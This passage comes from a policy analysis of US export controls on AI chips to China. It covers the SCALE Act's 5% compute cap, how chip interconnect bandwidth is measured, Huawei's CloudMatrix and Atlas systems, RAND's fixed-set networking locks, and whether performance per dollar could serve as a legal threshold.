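In April 2026, Moolenaar turned the letter into a bill, the *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act*, or SCALE Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its best-known provision limits the performance of individual chips. BIS would refuse exports to China and other "countries of concern" of any chip with more than 110% of the performance of the best chip they mass-produce. The same limit would apply to remote access.

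A Chinese chip sets the ceiling only if its makers produce enough of it to meet at least 25% of the yearly demand for AI hardware from all the companies concerned. If no chip qualifies, BIS would refuse all exports. If Huawei's 200,000 chips had all been of one model, that model would have qualified only if total demand was 800,000 chips or fewer. Strong Chinese demand, or production spread over several models, could therefore easily lead to a complete ban, even as Chinese chips improved.

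Despite this emphasis on the chip, the bill keeps the cap on national totals and halves it. BIS would presumptively refuse any licence that would raise "adversary AI hardware" above 5% of the hardware located in the United States and intended for use there. The bill also repeats the 50% volume cap from the January rule. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026) describes the 5% limit as covering hardware that adversaries control. The bill's definition is much broader, because it includes any hardware "accessible" to a company of concern, even remotely.

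| Limit | What counts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, country ceiling | TPP licensed since 2025 to companies without approved status | 790 million TPP |
| January 2026 rule | One product's exports to China and Macau | 50% of that product's US shipments |
| Moolenaar's letter, 2025 | China's own production plus chips sold to it | 10% of the US total |
| SCALE Act, 2026 | Hardware in countries of concern or accessible to their companies | 5% of hardware in the United States |

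A hypothetical example shows how much the definitions matter. Suppose the United States has 10 million H100-equivalents. China has produced 250,000 and imported 300,000, and its companies rent another 200,000 in other countries. China has 5.5% of the US total under the letter's definition, so exporters could still send it 450,000 more. It has 7.5% under the bill's definition, which also counts rented compute, and BIS would review every application with a presumption of denial.

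The bill's figure could be higher still, depending on what "accessible" means. If a cloud company has 100,000 chips that anyone may rent by the hour, and Chinese customers use 2,000 of them on an average day, either number might count. Chips in American data centres could also count towards China's total if Chinese companies can legally rent them, because the definition covers hardware outside the countries of concern and makes no exception for the United States. On the broadest reading, a few large public clouds might exceed 5% even with no further chip exports.

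The ownership test is broad too. A company is "of concern" if people or companies from the listed countries hold more than 10% of it, so a start-up in Singapore with a Chinese investor could qualify. But the definition of AI hardware is narrow, covering only items classified under 3A090, 4A090 and related categories, plus anything the Commerce Secretary adds. Nvidia's H20 runs language models quickly but does not meet the control list's thresholds, so it would not count toward China's total unless the Secretary added it.

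To apply the 5% limit, the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence would have to take an inventory. They would first publish metrics that include at least processing power, interconnect bandwidth and memory. For each metric, they would then estimate:

- the hardware installed in each country of concern, by quarter, separating locally designed from imported products
- the hardware that companies of concern own or control elsewhere
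- the hardware that these companies can legally use remotely but do not own
- the sum of all three as a percentage of the hardware in the United States

The 5% limit applies to each metric separately, so China could be below it for processing power and above it for memory. Counting memory separately accounts for chips with a low TPP and a lot of memory, as long as they fall within the definition of AI hardware. Interconnect bandwidth is less suitable for a national sum, because adding up the link speeds of chips in hundreds of unconnected data centres doesn't measure the bandwidth of any actual network.

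### National totals or concentration

ITIF argued that the United States should control the largest clusters instead of the number of chips in a country. It estimated that the systems used to train the most advanced models need 100,000 to 400,000 chips. Few companies can afford such a system, and some are large enough to see in satellite images. Moolenaar took the opposite view, arguing that American dominance depends as much on a nation's total compute as on which chips it can buy.

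Suppose two countries each have 500,000 H100-equivalents, split among five developers with 100,000 each in the first country and 5,000 organizations with 100 each in the second. Any national cap would apply equally to both. But running 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak for 30 days, a developer in the first country can do about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for a very large training run, while an organization in the second can do a thousandth of that. If the aim is to prevent a country from training frontier models, the second country is much less of a concern, and a cap on its total would mostly restrict hospitals, banks and universities.

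The difference nearly disappears when the two countries run finished models, because each copy of a model needs only a few chips. Both countries can serve about the same number of users or operate about the same number of AI agents. A government that wants to use AI on a large scale for surveillance, cyberattacks or military planning benefits from the country's total compute, whoever owns it. The case for national caps has therefore become stronger as developers and users devote more compute to running models.

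The two sides also disagree about how easily a scattered stock of chips could be concentrated. The 5,000 companies could sell their chips to one developer, or their government could order them to. Someone would still have to provide a building with enough power and a fast network, which would take time and be hard to hide. Where a government can give such orders, the national total is a reasonable upper bound on what a single developer might obtain, though a poor guide to what any developer has now.

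Measuring concentration by ownership misses the compute that a developer rents. The AI Diffusion Rule addressed this by prohibiting approved companies from training models above 10²⁶ operations for customers from outside the allied group, though the companies could still rent out capacity for running models. BIS evidently considered concentrated training the greater danger, at least outside the embargoed countries.

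Yet the rule would have allowed one nationally approved company to hold 5,064 million TPP in a country by 2027, over six times what it allowed all unapproved buyers there combined. BIS accepted this concentration because approved companies had to meet security standards, account for their chips twice a year and open their records to inspection. It worried less about a large supervised stock than about a smaller one that might end up in China. CSIS likewise interprets the country caps as an attempt to reduce the surplus of chips available to smugglers.

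CSIS also warned that countries Washington deliberately keeps a generation behind may build their own AI industries around open models, many of them Chinese. This objection is stronger against caps on friendly countries than against caps on China, which already faces a presumption of refusal for most advanced chips.

A regulator could cap a country's total compute and set a lower cap for any single developer. That would require figures for each developer as well as for each country. The inventories in the SCALE Act would divide hardware by quarter, location and the designer's home country, but not by individual owner or user. Congress could learn that China had reached 5% without learning how many developers held the chips.

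## Measuring how chips are networked

Aggregate TPP does not measure the network, although chips that share a task have to wait for data from one another. How long they wait depends largely on interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which chips can exchange data. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made this rate part of its test for AI chips in October 2022 and dropped it a year later. Companies have since built systems that connect dozens or hundreds of chips with the type of link that once joined only eight, which has renewed interest in how to measure a network.

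### What chips send to each other

A cluster has two networks. The faster one joins the chips within a scale-up domain, such as the eight H100s in a server or the 72 chips in a GB200 rack, and the slower one connects the domains. An H100's bandwidth on the faster network is listed as 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s), but that counts both directions, so the chip can send 450 GB/s to its neighbours. A common design gives each H100 a 400 Gbit/s connection to the slower network, which is 50 GB/s in each direction, or a ninth of the speed inside the server.

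An example shows why developers need both. Suppose 1,024 H100s in 128 servers train a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, processing four million tokens (words or parts of words) in each step. The eight chips in a server split every layer, and each server processes its own share of the text. If the chips run at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the arithmetic for one step takes about 4.1 seconds.

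During the step, the chips in a server must combine their partial results four times per layer. At the end of the step, all the servers average their gradients, the corrections each has calculated for the model's parameters. The table gives rough times for both exchanges on each network.

| Exchange | Data each chip sends per step | Time at 450 GB/s | Time at 50 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial results within layers | 287 gigabytes | 0.6 seconds | 5.7 seconds |
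| Gradients | 35 gigabytes | 0.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

Chips can send gradients while still calculating, so 0.7 seconds of traffic may add very little to a step of 4.1 seconds. Sending partial results over the slower network would take longer than the arithmetic, so developers keep that exchange inside the server. With traffic divided this way, domains of eight chips are enough for a lot of training.

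The slower network still has to be reasonably fast. If each server had a single 25 Gbit/s connection, its eight chips would need about 90 seconds to exchange their gradients and would be idle over 95% of the time. The cluster's aggregate TPP would still be 16.2 million.

Running a trained model places different demands on the network than training does. A small model fits on one server, and a company can serve more users by adding servers that don't communicate with each other. Large models need more communication between chips, especially those with a "mixture of experts" design. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. If the experts are on different chips, data has to travel to those chips and back in every layer that uses experts.

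Delay then matters as much as bandwidth, because the model cannot start on a token before it has finished the previous one. A model with 60 such layers and two exchanges in each needs 120 exchanges per token. If each exchange takes 20 microseconds, they add 2.4 milliseconds per token. At 100 microseconds, they add 12 milliseconds, which alone would keep the model below 84 tokens per second for each user.

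### The 600 GB/s condition

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if its speed multiplied by bit length reached 4,800 and it could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security measured this bandwidth by adding up the rates of all inputs and outputs in both directions, excluding connections to volatile memory. A bandwidth of at least 150 GB/s was enough on its own to put a chip into the lower-level entry 3A991, according to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor*.

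Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, has a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 GB/s, so the rule covered it. For the Chinese market, Nvidia made the A800, essentially an A100 with its links cut to 400 GB/s, and later the H800, a similar version of the H100. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* gives the H800's link speed as 300 GB/s, but DeepSeek, which trained its models on the chip, reported 400 GB/s. Both figures are below the threshold, as is the A800's, so Nvidia could sell both chips to China without limiting how fast they compute.

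In October 2023, BIS removed the bandwidth condition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) cited public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of how the first rule had affected national security. The rule itself was more specific. The Bureau of Industry and Security had learned that some chips outside the 2022 thresholds offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around the very parameter that BIS removed. (One of BIS's replies to public comments in the same document says that the agency "retains" the parameter, but the new thresholds do not include it.)

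DeepSeek-V3 later showed that the condition could not stop a skilled team from training a model near the state of the art. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, whose slower links made training harder to program. Its engineers avoided splitting layers across chips, sent each token to experts on at most four servers, and set aside 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip to handle communication, which left less capacity for computation.

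CSIS criticises the condition on other grounds, arguing that manufacturers could understate their chips' bandwidth or sell chips with adjustable links. The objection about adjustable links is weak because the 2022 text covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" 600 GB/s, and Nvidia said that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit, according to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*. The objection about understated bandwidth is stronger, since BIS took the rate from the manufacturer's own manual or brochure. However, Nvidia had no need to understate the A800's bandwidth, because the chip was legal when described accurately.

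BIS replaced the bandwidth condition with one based on performance density, which does not depend on how fast a chip communicates. CSET describes performance density as a rough indicator of how advanced a chip is. The new rule tightened the limits on arithmetic but removed the limit on link speed, so Nvidia could give its next chip for China, the H20, the full 900 GB/s of an H100, more than twice the rate of the A800, although its arithmetic was slow.

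The American ratings reflect one small part of the network. CSET explains that exporters must calculate TPP and density at the highest level of integration, up to a whole circuit board. Two chips on the same board count as one, while two chips on separate boards in the same server count separately, no matter how fast the cable between them is.

Bandwidth returned as a licensing criterion in April 2025, through notices to individual companies. NVIDIA disclosed that the notice it received required a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Intel told its Chinese customers the exact thresholds, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients*, which cites the Financial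 Times. A chip needed a licence if it reached 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s of input/output bandwidth, or 1,700 GB/s of the two combined.

The H20 reads its memory at 4,000 GB/s, which alone puts it far above the first and third limits. Its 900 GB/s links are below the second limit, which covers input and output. That limit matters mainly for chips with unusually fast links and slow memory.

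### How much a larger domain helps

Nvidia has advertised that its GB200 rack runs models 30 times faster per chip than the H200. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, attributes part of the difference to the network. An H200 normally sits in a network domain of eight chips, but the benchmark spread one large mixture-of-experts model over up to 64 chips and required fast answers for each user.

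IFP found three points in Nvidia's results where the H200's throughput fell sharply.

| Cluster grows beyond | Tokens per second before | Tokens per second after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 chips | 24 | 17 | 71% |
| 16 chips | 11.5 | 8.5 | 74% |
| 32 chips | 5.5 | 3 | 55% |

Multiplying the three shares shows that the chips did about 29% of the work they would have done without those drops. The cluster's aggregate TPP did not reflect this large loss because it stayed proportional to the number of chips.

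Other workloads lose much less. When Nvidia allowed the same kind of model to answer at only four tokens per second, the GB200's advantage shrank from 30 times to five. Industry specialists told IFP that models without experts, and small models with them, lose little or nothing from eight-chip domains. The specialists also saw little loss in training, except perhaps in clusters of well over 100,000 chips. Training needs less bandwidth across domains because developers can arrange the work around the network, as in the example of the 128 servers.

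The evidence is less clear for the middle of the range. IFP reports that commercial services typically run at 70 to somewhat over 200 tokens per second for each user, and that many mixture-of-experts models have major losses only above 300. But it also reports an expert estimate that H200s in eight-chip domains are 2.5 to 5 times less cost-effective than Blackwell chips for typical large models of this kind. That estimate also reflects the price and speed of the chips, so it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the network.

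Both sets of evidence come from parties to a dispute. Nvidia chose a benchmark that favoured its new product, and IFP was arguing that the older H200 was still too powerful to sell to China. IFP's calculation for the 3.5-fold loss is easy to check, but its claims about small losses rest mainly on conversations with unnamed experts. DeepSeek's experience with the H800 supports the claim about training.

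### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei has used the network to compensate for weaker chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 puts 384 Ascend 910C chips into a single scale-up domain that fills 16 racks. SemiAnalysis compared it with Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack in April 2025.

| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the domain | 72 | 384 |
| 16-bit speed, petaflops | 180 | 300 |
| Memory on the chips, terabytes | 14 | 49 |
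| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 576 | 1,229 |
| Link speed per chip, each direction, GB/s | 900 | 350 |
| Power, kilowatts | 145 | 559 |

The Huawei system is 1.7 times as fast as the Nvidia rack, even though each Huawei chip is only about a third as fast as an Nvidia chip. It uses 3.9 times as much power, or 2.3 times as much energy per operation. It also needs thousands of optical transceivers, because copper cables cannot carry such fast signals across 16 racks. A country with plenty of electricity and few advanced chips could reasonably accept these drawbacks.

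These are theoretical peaks. Huawei engineers and their partners published measurements in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo and colleagues, 2025). Bandwidth between servers was within 3% of bandwidth inside a server, so the 384 chips form one domain in practice. Running DeepSeek-R1, a large mixture-of-experts model, each chip processed 6,688 input tokens per second. It generated 1,943 tokens per second when users could wait up to 50 milliseconds for each token, and 538 when the limit was 15.

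DeepSeek has reported about 1,850 generated tokens per second for each H800 in its own service, where chips are grouped in domains of eight. Huawei's chip has a lower rated speed, so it made better use of that speed. However, the two chips have nearly the same memory bandwidth, which often limits this kind of work, and DeepSeek's figure is an average from daily operation rather than a test result. The comparison suggests that the large domain helped modestly at this speed. Its advantage should be greater at 15 milliseconds, but DeepSeek did not publish a matching figure.

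Huawei is also at a disadvantage on reliability. According to IFP, the software for its chips tends to malfunction and is hard to fix, especially in larger clusters. A fault in one of 384 tightly connected chips can interrupt the work of the others, and the figures in the table don't account for this.

Huawei announced much larger successors in September 2025. It planned the Atlas 950 SuperPoD for the fourth quarter of 2026, with 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips, 8,000 petaflops at 8 bits and 1,152 terabytes of memory. The company put the total bandwidth of the links at 16.3 million GB/s, or about 2,000 GB/s per chip. The Atlas 950 SuperCluster would connect 64 SuperPoDs through a slower network, for 524,288 chips in total.

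Huawei published these specifications about a year before the planned launch, so they are weaker evidence than the measurements from CloudMatrix. Supply is also a constraint, because a single SuperCluster would use more than twice as many chips as the US Commerce Department expected Huawei to make in all of 2025. But one SuperPoD needs only 8,192 chips, and its domain would be over 100 times the size of Nvidia's 72-chip rack.

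### Candidate metrics

A regulator could try to account for the network in aggregate TPP in several ways. One CloudMatrix 384 and a group of 304 H100s in 38 ordinary servers are useful for testing them, because each system has an aggregate TPP of about 4.8 million.

The simplest measure is the number of chips in the scale-up domain. It is 384 for the Huawei system and eight for the H100s, and the Huawei system is indeed better suited to running a very large model quickly. But the measure leaves out the speed of the chips and their links, as well as how the chips are connected. Google's Ironwood, an AI chip of its own design, comes in domains of up to 9,216, but each chip connects directly to only six neighbours. Data for a distant chip has to pass through many others, so the domain is less useful for some tasks than its size suggests.

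Domain size can also change after the sale. In 2023, Nvidia marketed a switch that could join 256 chips of the H100's generation, and it now markets the same switch for domains of eight. IFP speculates that Nvidia disabled the larger setting in firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware, and that Chinese buyers might be able to restore it with technical help. Google set a precedent in 2020 by joining two eight-chip A100 systems into a domain of 16. The switches are not under export control, according to IFP, and BIS said in 2023 that it would not classify a switch as a computer even if the switch met the performance thresholds.

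Adding up the bandwidth of all the links can be a worse measure, though it looks more precise, because it measures how much data the chips can send but not how many other chips the data can reach. The CloudMatrix chips can together send 134,000 GB/s over their fast links. The 304 H100s can send 137,000 GB/s because each has faster links, and that total would be the same if someone unplugged every cable between their 38 servers.

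Supercomputer engineers have a better measure, called bisection bandwidth. They divide the machine into two equal halves where the capacity between them is lowest, and measure how much data can cross per second. For CloudMatrix, this is about 67,000 GB/s in each direction. For the H100 servers, with 50 GB/s per chip on the slower network, it is about 7,600 GB/s, and it would be zero without cables between the servers.

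Bisection bandwidth is a suitable measure of whether chips can act as one machine, but a threshold based on it could mislead. A ninefold difference in bisection bandwidth may make almost no difference to a training run that developers have arranged around eight-chip servers. Composite Theoretical Performance, the rating for whole computers that the United States used in the 1990s, partly allowed for this by giving no extra credit for channel speeds above a certain limit. A similar cap would suit a control aimed at training if it were set near the speed at which exchanging gradients stops delaying the work. That cap would be too low for a control aimed at running large models at high speed, where faster links still help.

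Measured throughput avoids these choices by testing the whole system. The best-known benchmarks, MLPerf, are run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The training tests measure how long a system takes to train a given model to a set level of quality, so the result reflects chips, memory, network and software together. In 2023, a system with 3,584 H100s completed the test based on GPT-3 in 10.9 minutes. A year later, Nvidia completed it in 3.4 minutes with 11,616 H100s. The number of chips and the speed both rose 3.2-fold, which implies that the larger network caused almost no loss. However, Nvidia had also improved its software in the meantime, which may have masked some of the loss from the network.

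Benchmarks work well when companies want high scores. Under an export control, a company trying to stay below a threshold would have a reason to submit a slow result, which it could get by choosing poor settings. Software also improves after the test, so a system that passed in January could exceed the limit by June with no change to the hardware. Benchmark organisers replace outdated models from time to time, as they did with GPT-3 in 2025, and a regulator would then have to set a new threshold.

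The choice of task matters just as much. Nvidia's comparison of the GB200 and H200 gave a ratio of 30 at one answering speed and 5 at another, with the same hardware. A regulator could require several tests and use the highest result, as TPP does with number formats, but nobody could calculate that result from a data sheet before ordering the machine.

Bisection bandwidth is the most useful of these measures for describing an existing cluster, if inspectors can see its wiring. A benchmark is more useful for checking whether a formula produces sensible ratings. Neither is practical as a condition for selling a single chip, because both depend on what the buyer connects it to.

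### Fixing the set in advance

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Kulp and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, describes a "fixed set" proposal under which a manufacturer could limit chips' networking before selling them. Chips would communicate at full speed only with other members of a set that the manufacturer or a regulator had approved. They would keep a slow connection to everything else, so that the owner could load data and collect results. A hospital could buy a set of 32 chips and use it normally, but it could not combine the set with 31 others to build a cluster of 1,024 chips.

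To restrict which chips can be networked together, each chip must be able to identify the others. One approach gives every chip a secret cryptographic key and a list of approved partners, and the chip refuses a fast connection to any device that cannot prove it is on the list. The manufacturer would also have to limit the chip's ordinary connections, since an owner could otherwise send the traffic through the server's network cards. Replacing a broken chip would require an authorised change to the list.

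The speed limit on the slow connection is the hardest part to set. Suppose each set of 32 H100s has an outside connection of 1 GB/s, and an owner tries to train the 70-billion-parameter model on 32 sets. Exchanging gradients would take about 280 seconds after every 4.1 seconds of arithmetic, which makes ordinary training impractical. But researchers have developed methods in which each set of chips trains alone and exchanges results only every few hundred steps. With one exchange per 500 steps, the same connection would add only about 14% to the training time. These methods tend to produce a somewhat worse model as the number of sets grows, so the limit would still have some effect.

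Smaller sets are a better defence against that workaround. A set that trains alone has to hold the whole model, plus its gradients and other working data, which commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter. The 70-billion-parameter model would need 1,120 gigabytes. Eight H100s have 640, so a set of that size could not train the model without moving data to slower memory or using other space-saving methods. Limiting the size of a set therefore restricts model size as well as training speed. The limit would have to specify memory as well as the number of chips, since eight newer chips have far more memory.

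The proposal would do little to limit the use of models small enough to run inside one set, since a buyer could serve more users by adding sets. It would therefore complement a cap on total compute without replacing it.

RAND's work was a design study, and the components it calls for are at different stages of development. Chips already use cryptographic keys to check their firmware, and the A800 shows that Nvidia can sell chips with permanently slower links. A lock that identifies each partner and withstands an owner with years of physical access is much harder to build. Rewriting the firmware may remove a limit that exists only there, and the restriction on Nvidia's 256-chip switch is such a limit if IFP is right. In early 2026, BIS drafted a rule that would have exempted small buyers who ran a software version of the lock, but it withdrew the draft in March.

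## Measuring performance per dollar

A buyer who can't get fast chips can often buy more slow ones. If the slow chips can do the same job in larger numbers, a limit on chip speed makes each unit of computing more expensive but does not stop the buyer. The size of the increase depends on price-performance, the performance a buyer gets per dollar. In its December 2025 analysis of selling H200s to China, IFP argued that price-performance matters most for a cluster, if buyers can network the chips in similar ways.

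### Separate ratios for training and inference

Because arithmetic speed usually limits training and memory bandwidth usually limits inference (the running of a finished model), IFP uses two ratios:

training price-performance = operations per second ÷ cost

inference price-performance = memory bandwidth ÷ cost

The cost can be a purchase price or an hourly rent. The table applies both ratios to eight-chip servers, using IFP's median cloud rents.

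| Server | Rent per hour | 8-bit petaflops per dollar of hourly rent | Terabytes per second per dollar of hourly rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $41.24 | 0.87 | 1.55 |
| B200 | $35.40 | 1.02 | 1.81 |
| H200 | $22.58 | 0.71 | 1.70 |

For the same money, H200 servers supply 81% of the 8-bit speed of B300 servers but 10% more memory bandwidth. Renting servers for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% of peak speed would cost about $98 million with H200s and $80 million with B300s.

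Nvidia advertised a 30-fold advantage for the GB200 over the H200, which also shrinks once price is included. IFP divides the 30 by 2 because few companies were using the GB200's 4-bit arithmetic, by 3.5 for networking losses and by 2.5 for price, which leaves an advantage of 1.7. The divisor for price looks too large. By IFP's own rental figures, a B200 server costs only 1.6 times as much as an H200 server, and dividing by 1.6 instead would leave an advantage of 2.7. A GB200 may cost more than a B200, but IFP applies the same 2.5 to a benchmark of the B200. Both results fit IFP's overall estimate that Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB200, is one to five times as cost-effective as the H200 for inference.

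### Matching a B300 cluster with H200s

In its main calculation, IFP estimates the cost of matching a B300 cluster's 8-bit speed with H200s. A B300 server performs 36 petaflops and an H200 server 16, so it takes 2.25 H200 servers to replace one B300 server. IFP then compares three parts of the cost. It takes each part's share of the total from the research group Epoch AI, which analysed 41 clusters used to train leading models.

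| Part of the cost | Share in a B300 cluster | H200 cost relative to B300 cost | Share × relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71% | 2.25 × 22.58 ÷ 41.24 = 1.23 | 0.87 |
| Networking | 19% | 2.25 | 0.43 |
| Energy | 10% | 2.25 × 10.2 ÷ 15.1 = 1.52 | 0.15 |
| Total | 100% | | 1.45 |

The energy row uses each server's maximum power in kilowatts. The H200 cluster costs 1.45 times as much as the B300 cluster, which IFP rounds to 50% extra, so a dollar spent on H200s buys about 69% as much training speed. In its forecasts of China's total compute, IFP rounded this to 70% and assumed that Chinese companies would spend the same amount on H200s as on Blackwell chips.

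More than half of the extra cost is for the network. IFP assumes that every chip needs equally expensive switches, cables and transceivers, however fast it is. If a slower chip could use a proportionately cheaper connection, the two networks would cost the same and the total would fall to 1.22.

IFP also assumes that cloud rents are in the same ratio as server purchase prices. Cloud companies normally include electricity and networking in the rent, so a customer who rents would pay only about 1.23 times as much for H200s. But IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), published six weeks earlier, estimated a B300 server at $530,000 and cited prices of $400,000 to $500,000 for an H200 server in May 2025. At those prices, the H200 cluster would cost 1.8 to 2.1 times as much. H200 prices may have fallen between May and December, but the gap is too large to treat 1.45 as precise,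 and IFP calls its numbers high-level estimates.

The next table repeats the calculation with later rents and no other changes. The Nebius figures are one cloud company's list prices, reported in 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. The implied rents come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Source of the rents | H200 per chip-hour | B300 per chip-hour | Cost of the H200 cluster (B300 = 1) |
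|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, December 2025 | $2.82 | $5.16 | 1.45 |
| Nebius, before October 2026 | $4.50 | $7.85 | 1.50 |
| Nebius, from October 2026 | $5.40 | $9.50 | 1.49 |
| Implied rents, November 21, 2026 | $6.00 | $11.51 | 1.41 |
| Implied rents, November 28, 2026 | $6.88 | $10.85 | 1.59 |

Nebius raised both rents by about a fifth, which barely changed the comparison. In late November the implied rents moved in opposite directions, and the H200's penalty rose from 41% to 59% in a week. But across the whole table, the result stays within about 10% of IFP's figure, even though rents roughly doubled.

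The number format has a much larger effect. At 4 bits, a B300 server performs 108 petaflops, so it takes 6.75 H200 servers to match it, and the H200 cluster costs 4.4 times as much. In late 2025, industry experts told IFP that no company was yet using this extra speed to train models.

The same method shows that old chips are a poor substitute. Based on their 16-bit speeds, a cluster of A100s would cost about 3 times as much as the B300 cluster, and a cluster of V100s, which need no export licence, would cost about 10 times as much. Networking would account for two-thirds of the V100 cluster's cost.

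### The B30A

Nvidia planned the B30A chip for the Chinese market, but in November 2025 the Trump administration decided not to allow its export. According to press reports that IFP used, the chip would have had one processor die and four stacks of memory, half of what a B300 has. IFP therefore expected half the performance, with a TPP of about 30,000. The reported price was about $22,500, compared with $53,000 for a B300, so the B30A would have provided half the performance for 42% of the price.

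In a cluster, some of that advantage disappears because a server's other parts cost about the same whichever chip it holds. IFP had no server prices for the B30A, so it estimated them from older products. An H200 server costs about ten times as much as one H200, while an H20 server costs about 13 times as much as one H20. Applying these multiples gives $293,000 for a B30A server, or 55% of the B300 server's price.

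Matching a B300 cluster takes twice as many B30A servers, which together cost 1.1 times as much. The network costs twice as much, and energy costs 0.8 times as much. Using the same cost shares of 71% for servers, 19% for networking and 10% for energy, the whole cluster costs 1.24 times as much, which IFP rounds to 20% extra. The energy figure is weak because IFP assumed that power would fall as much from the B300 to the B30A as from the H200 to the H20. But if a B30A server used exactly half the power of a B300 server, the cluster would still cost only about 1.26 times as much.

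A TPP ceiling of 40,000 would allow the B30A and block the B300, although equivalent clusters built from the two chips would differ in cost by about a quarter. The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips sets the ceiling at 21,000, which allows the H200 and blocks the B30A. The B30A has almost twice the TPP of the H200, but an H200 cluster would cost only about 17% more than a B30A cluster with the same 8-bit speed.

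### When money is not the limit

These comparisons assume that a buyer with enough money can get as many chips as it wants and use them all. Electricity may be the first limit. Suppose a company wants the 8-bit speed of 100,000 B300s. Excluding cooling, it could use 12,500 B300 servers drawing up to 189 megawatts in total, or 28,125 H200 servers drawing up to 287 megawatts. If its site has only 189 megawatts, H200s can supply about two-thirds of the speed it wants, no matter how much it spends. Reaching the full speed with H200s would also require room for more than twice as many servers.

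Using V100s would require 3.6 million chips and almost 1,600 megawatts. Power is less of a constraint for China as a whole, which IFP says has several times the generating capacity of the United States, but a developer still needs the electricity at its training site.

Software can also make a cheap chip expensive to use. By IFP's figures, the H200's rated 8-bit speed per dollar is only 16% higher than that of Huawei's Ascend 910C. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by McGuire at the Council on Foreign Relations, cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, although its rated speed is about 76% of the H100's. If the 60% figure applied to training, the H200's advantage per dollar would grow to about 46%. That estimate still excludes the time engineers spend moving programs to a new chip and dealing with malfunctions.

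Chip supply is the most serious limit. McGuire assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei would produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027. Chinese developers cannot make up for slow domestic chips by buying more if the factories cannot produce them. An IFP report on the H20 quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying, "Money has never been the problem for us".

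IFP agrees that supply limits China's own production, which it put at 1 to 2% of US output for 2026. Its price calculation applies where an American company is allowed to sell in quantity, so it is better suited to judging the effect of approving the H200 than of refusing all exports. Supply could still matter if the H200 is approved, because the chip uses much of the same memory and packaging capacity as Blackwell chips, and Nvidia might have to make fewer Blackwell chips to fill large Chinese orders.

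### Price as a legal threshold

BIS's chip thresholds, the AI Diffusion Rule, the January 2026 rule, the remote-access rule and the SCALE Act all limit technical ratings or quantities, and none limits price or performance per dollar. IFP used price-performance to argue about which chips to approve, but it did not propose a price threshold when it recommended controls on inference chips in 2025. It suggested either covering any data-centre chip that contains memory already under export control or adding a threshold for memory bandwidth.

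Export law uses dollar values for other purposes. For example, the exemption for foreign goods with little American content compares the value of that content with the value of the whole product. But that calculation can rely on the particular sale taking place. A price-performance threshold would need a price that represents what buyers in general pay for a chip, and there may be no such price.

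Carmen Li, who runs the data company Silicon Data, says two companies can pay very different prices for identical computing without knowing which got the better deal, according to 财联社's *AI算力开启金融化时代* (2026). Silicon Data sells price benchmarks, so Li has a commercial interest in this claim, but other evidence supports it. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a price of $2.74 an hour for completed H100 rentals in October 2026 and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones.

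Suppose BIS had set a limit of 700 trillion 8-bit operations per second per dollar of hourly rent. The H100 would exceed the limit at its transaction price (722) but fall well below it at its advertised price (561). The B300 would also fall below it at its implied rent in late November (about 415). The rule could therefore have restricted the H100 while allowing the newer and much faster B300.

Performance per dollar also depends on the length of the contract. Between May and November 2026, the spot rent for a B200 rose 28%, while the price of a two-year contract rose 14%, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Performance per dollar therefore fell by 22% for spot customers and 12% for those signing two-year contracts, with no change to the chip.

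Scarcity lowers a chip's performance per dollar by raising its price. 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on the company's November 2026 earnings call that customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, at up to twice the original price. If a chip's rent doubles, its performance per dollar halves. A shortage could therefore push the chip below the threshold and free it from control just when additional chips are most valuable.

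The seller can also choose the price. In early 2025, an eight-chip H20 server cost about $150,000, roughly a third of the price of an H200 server, although the two chips have processor dies of the same size. IFP notes that Nvidia accepted a lower margin in order to sell the H20 in China. If a law capped performance per dollar, Nvidia could raise a chip's price until it complied. The cap would still have some effect, because the buyer would get less computing for its money, as if it were paying a tax to Nvidia. But Nvidia could undo that effect by giving the buyer a discount on software, networking equipment or later orders.

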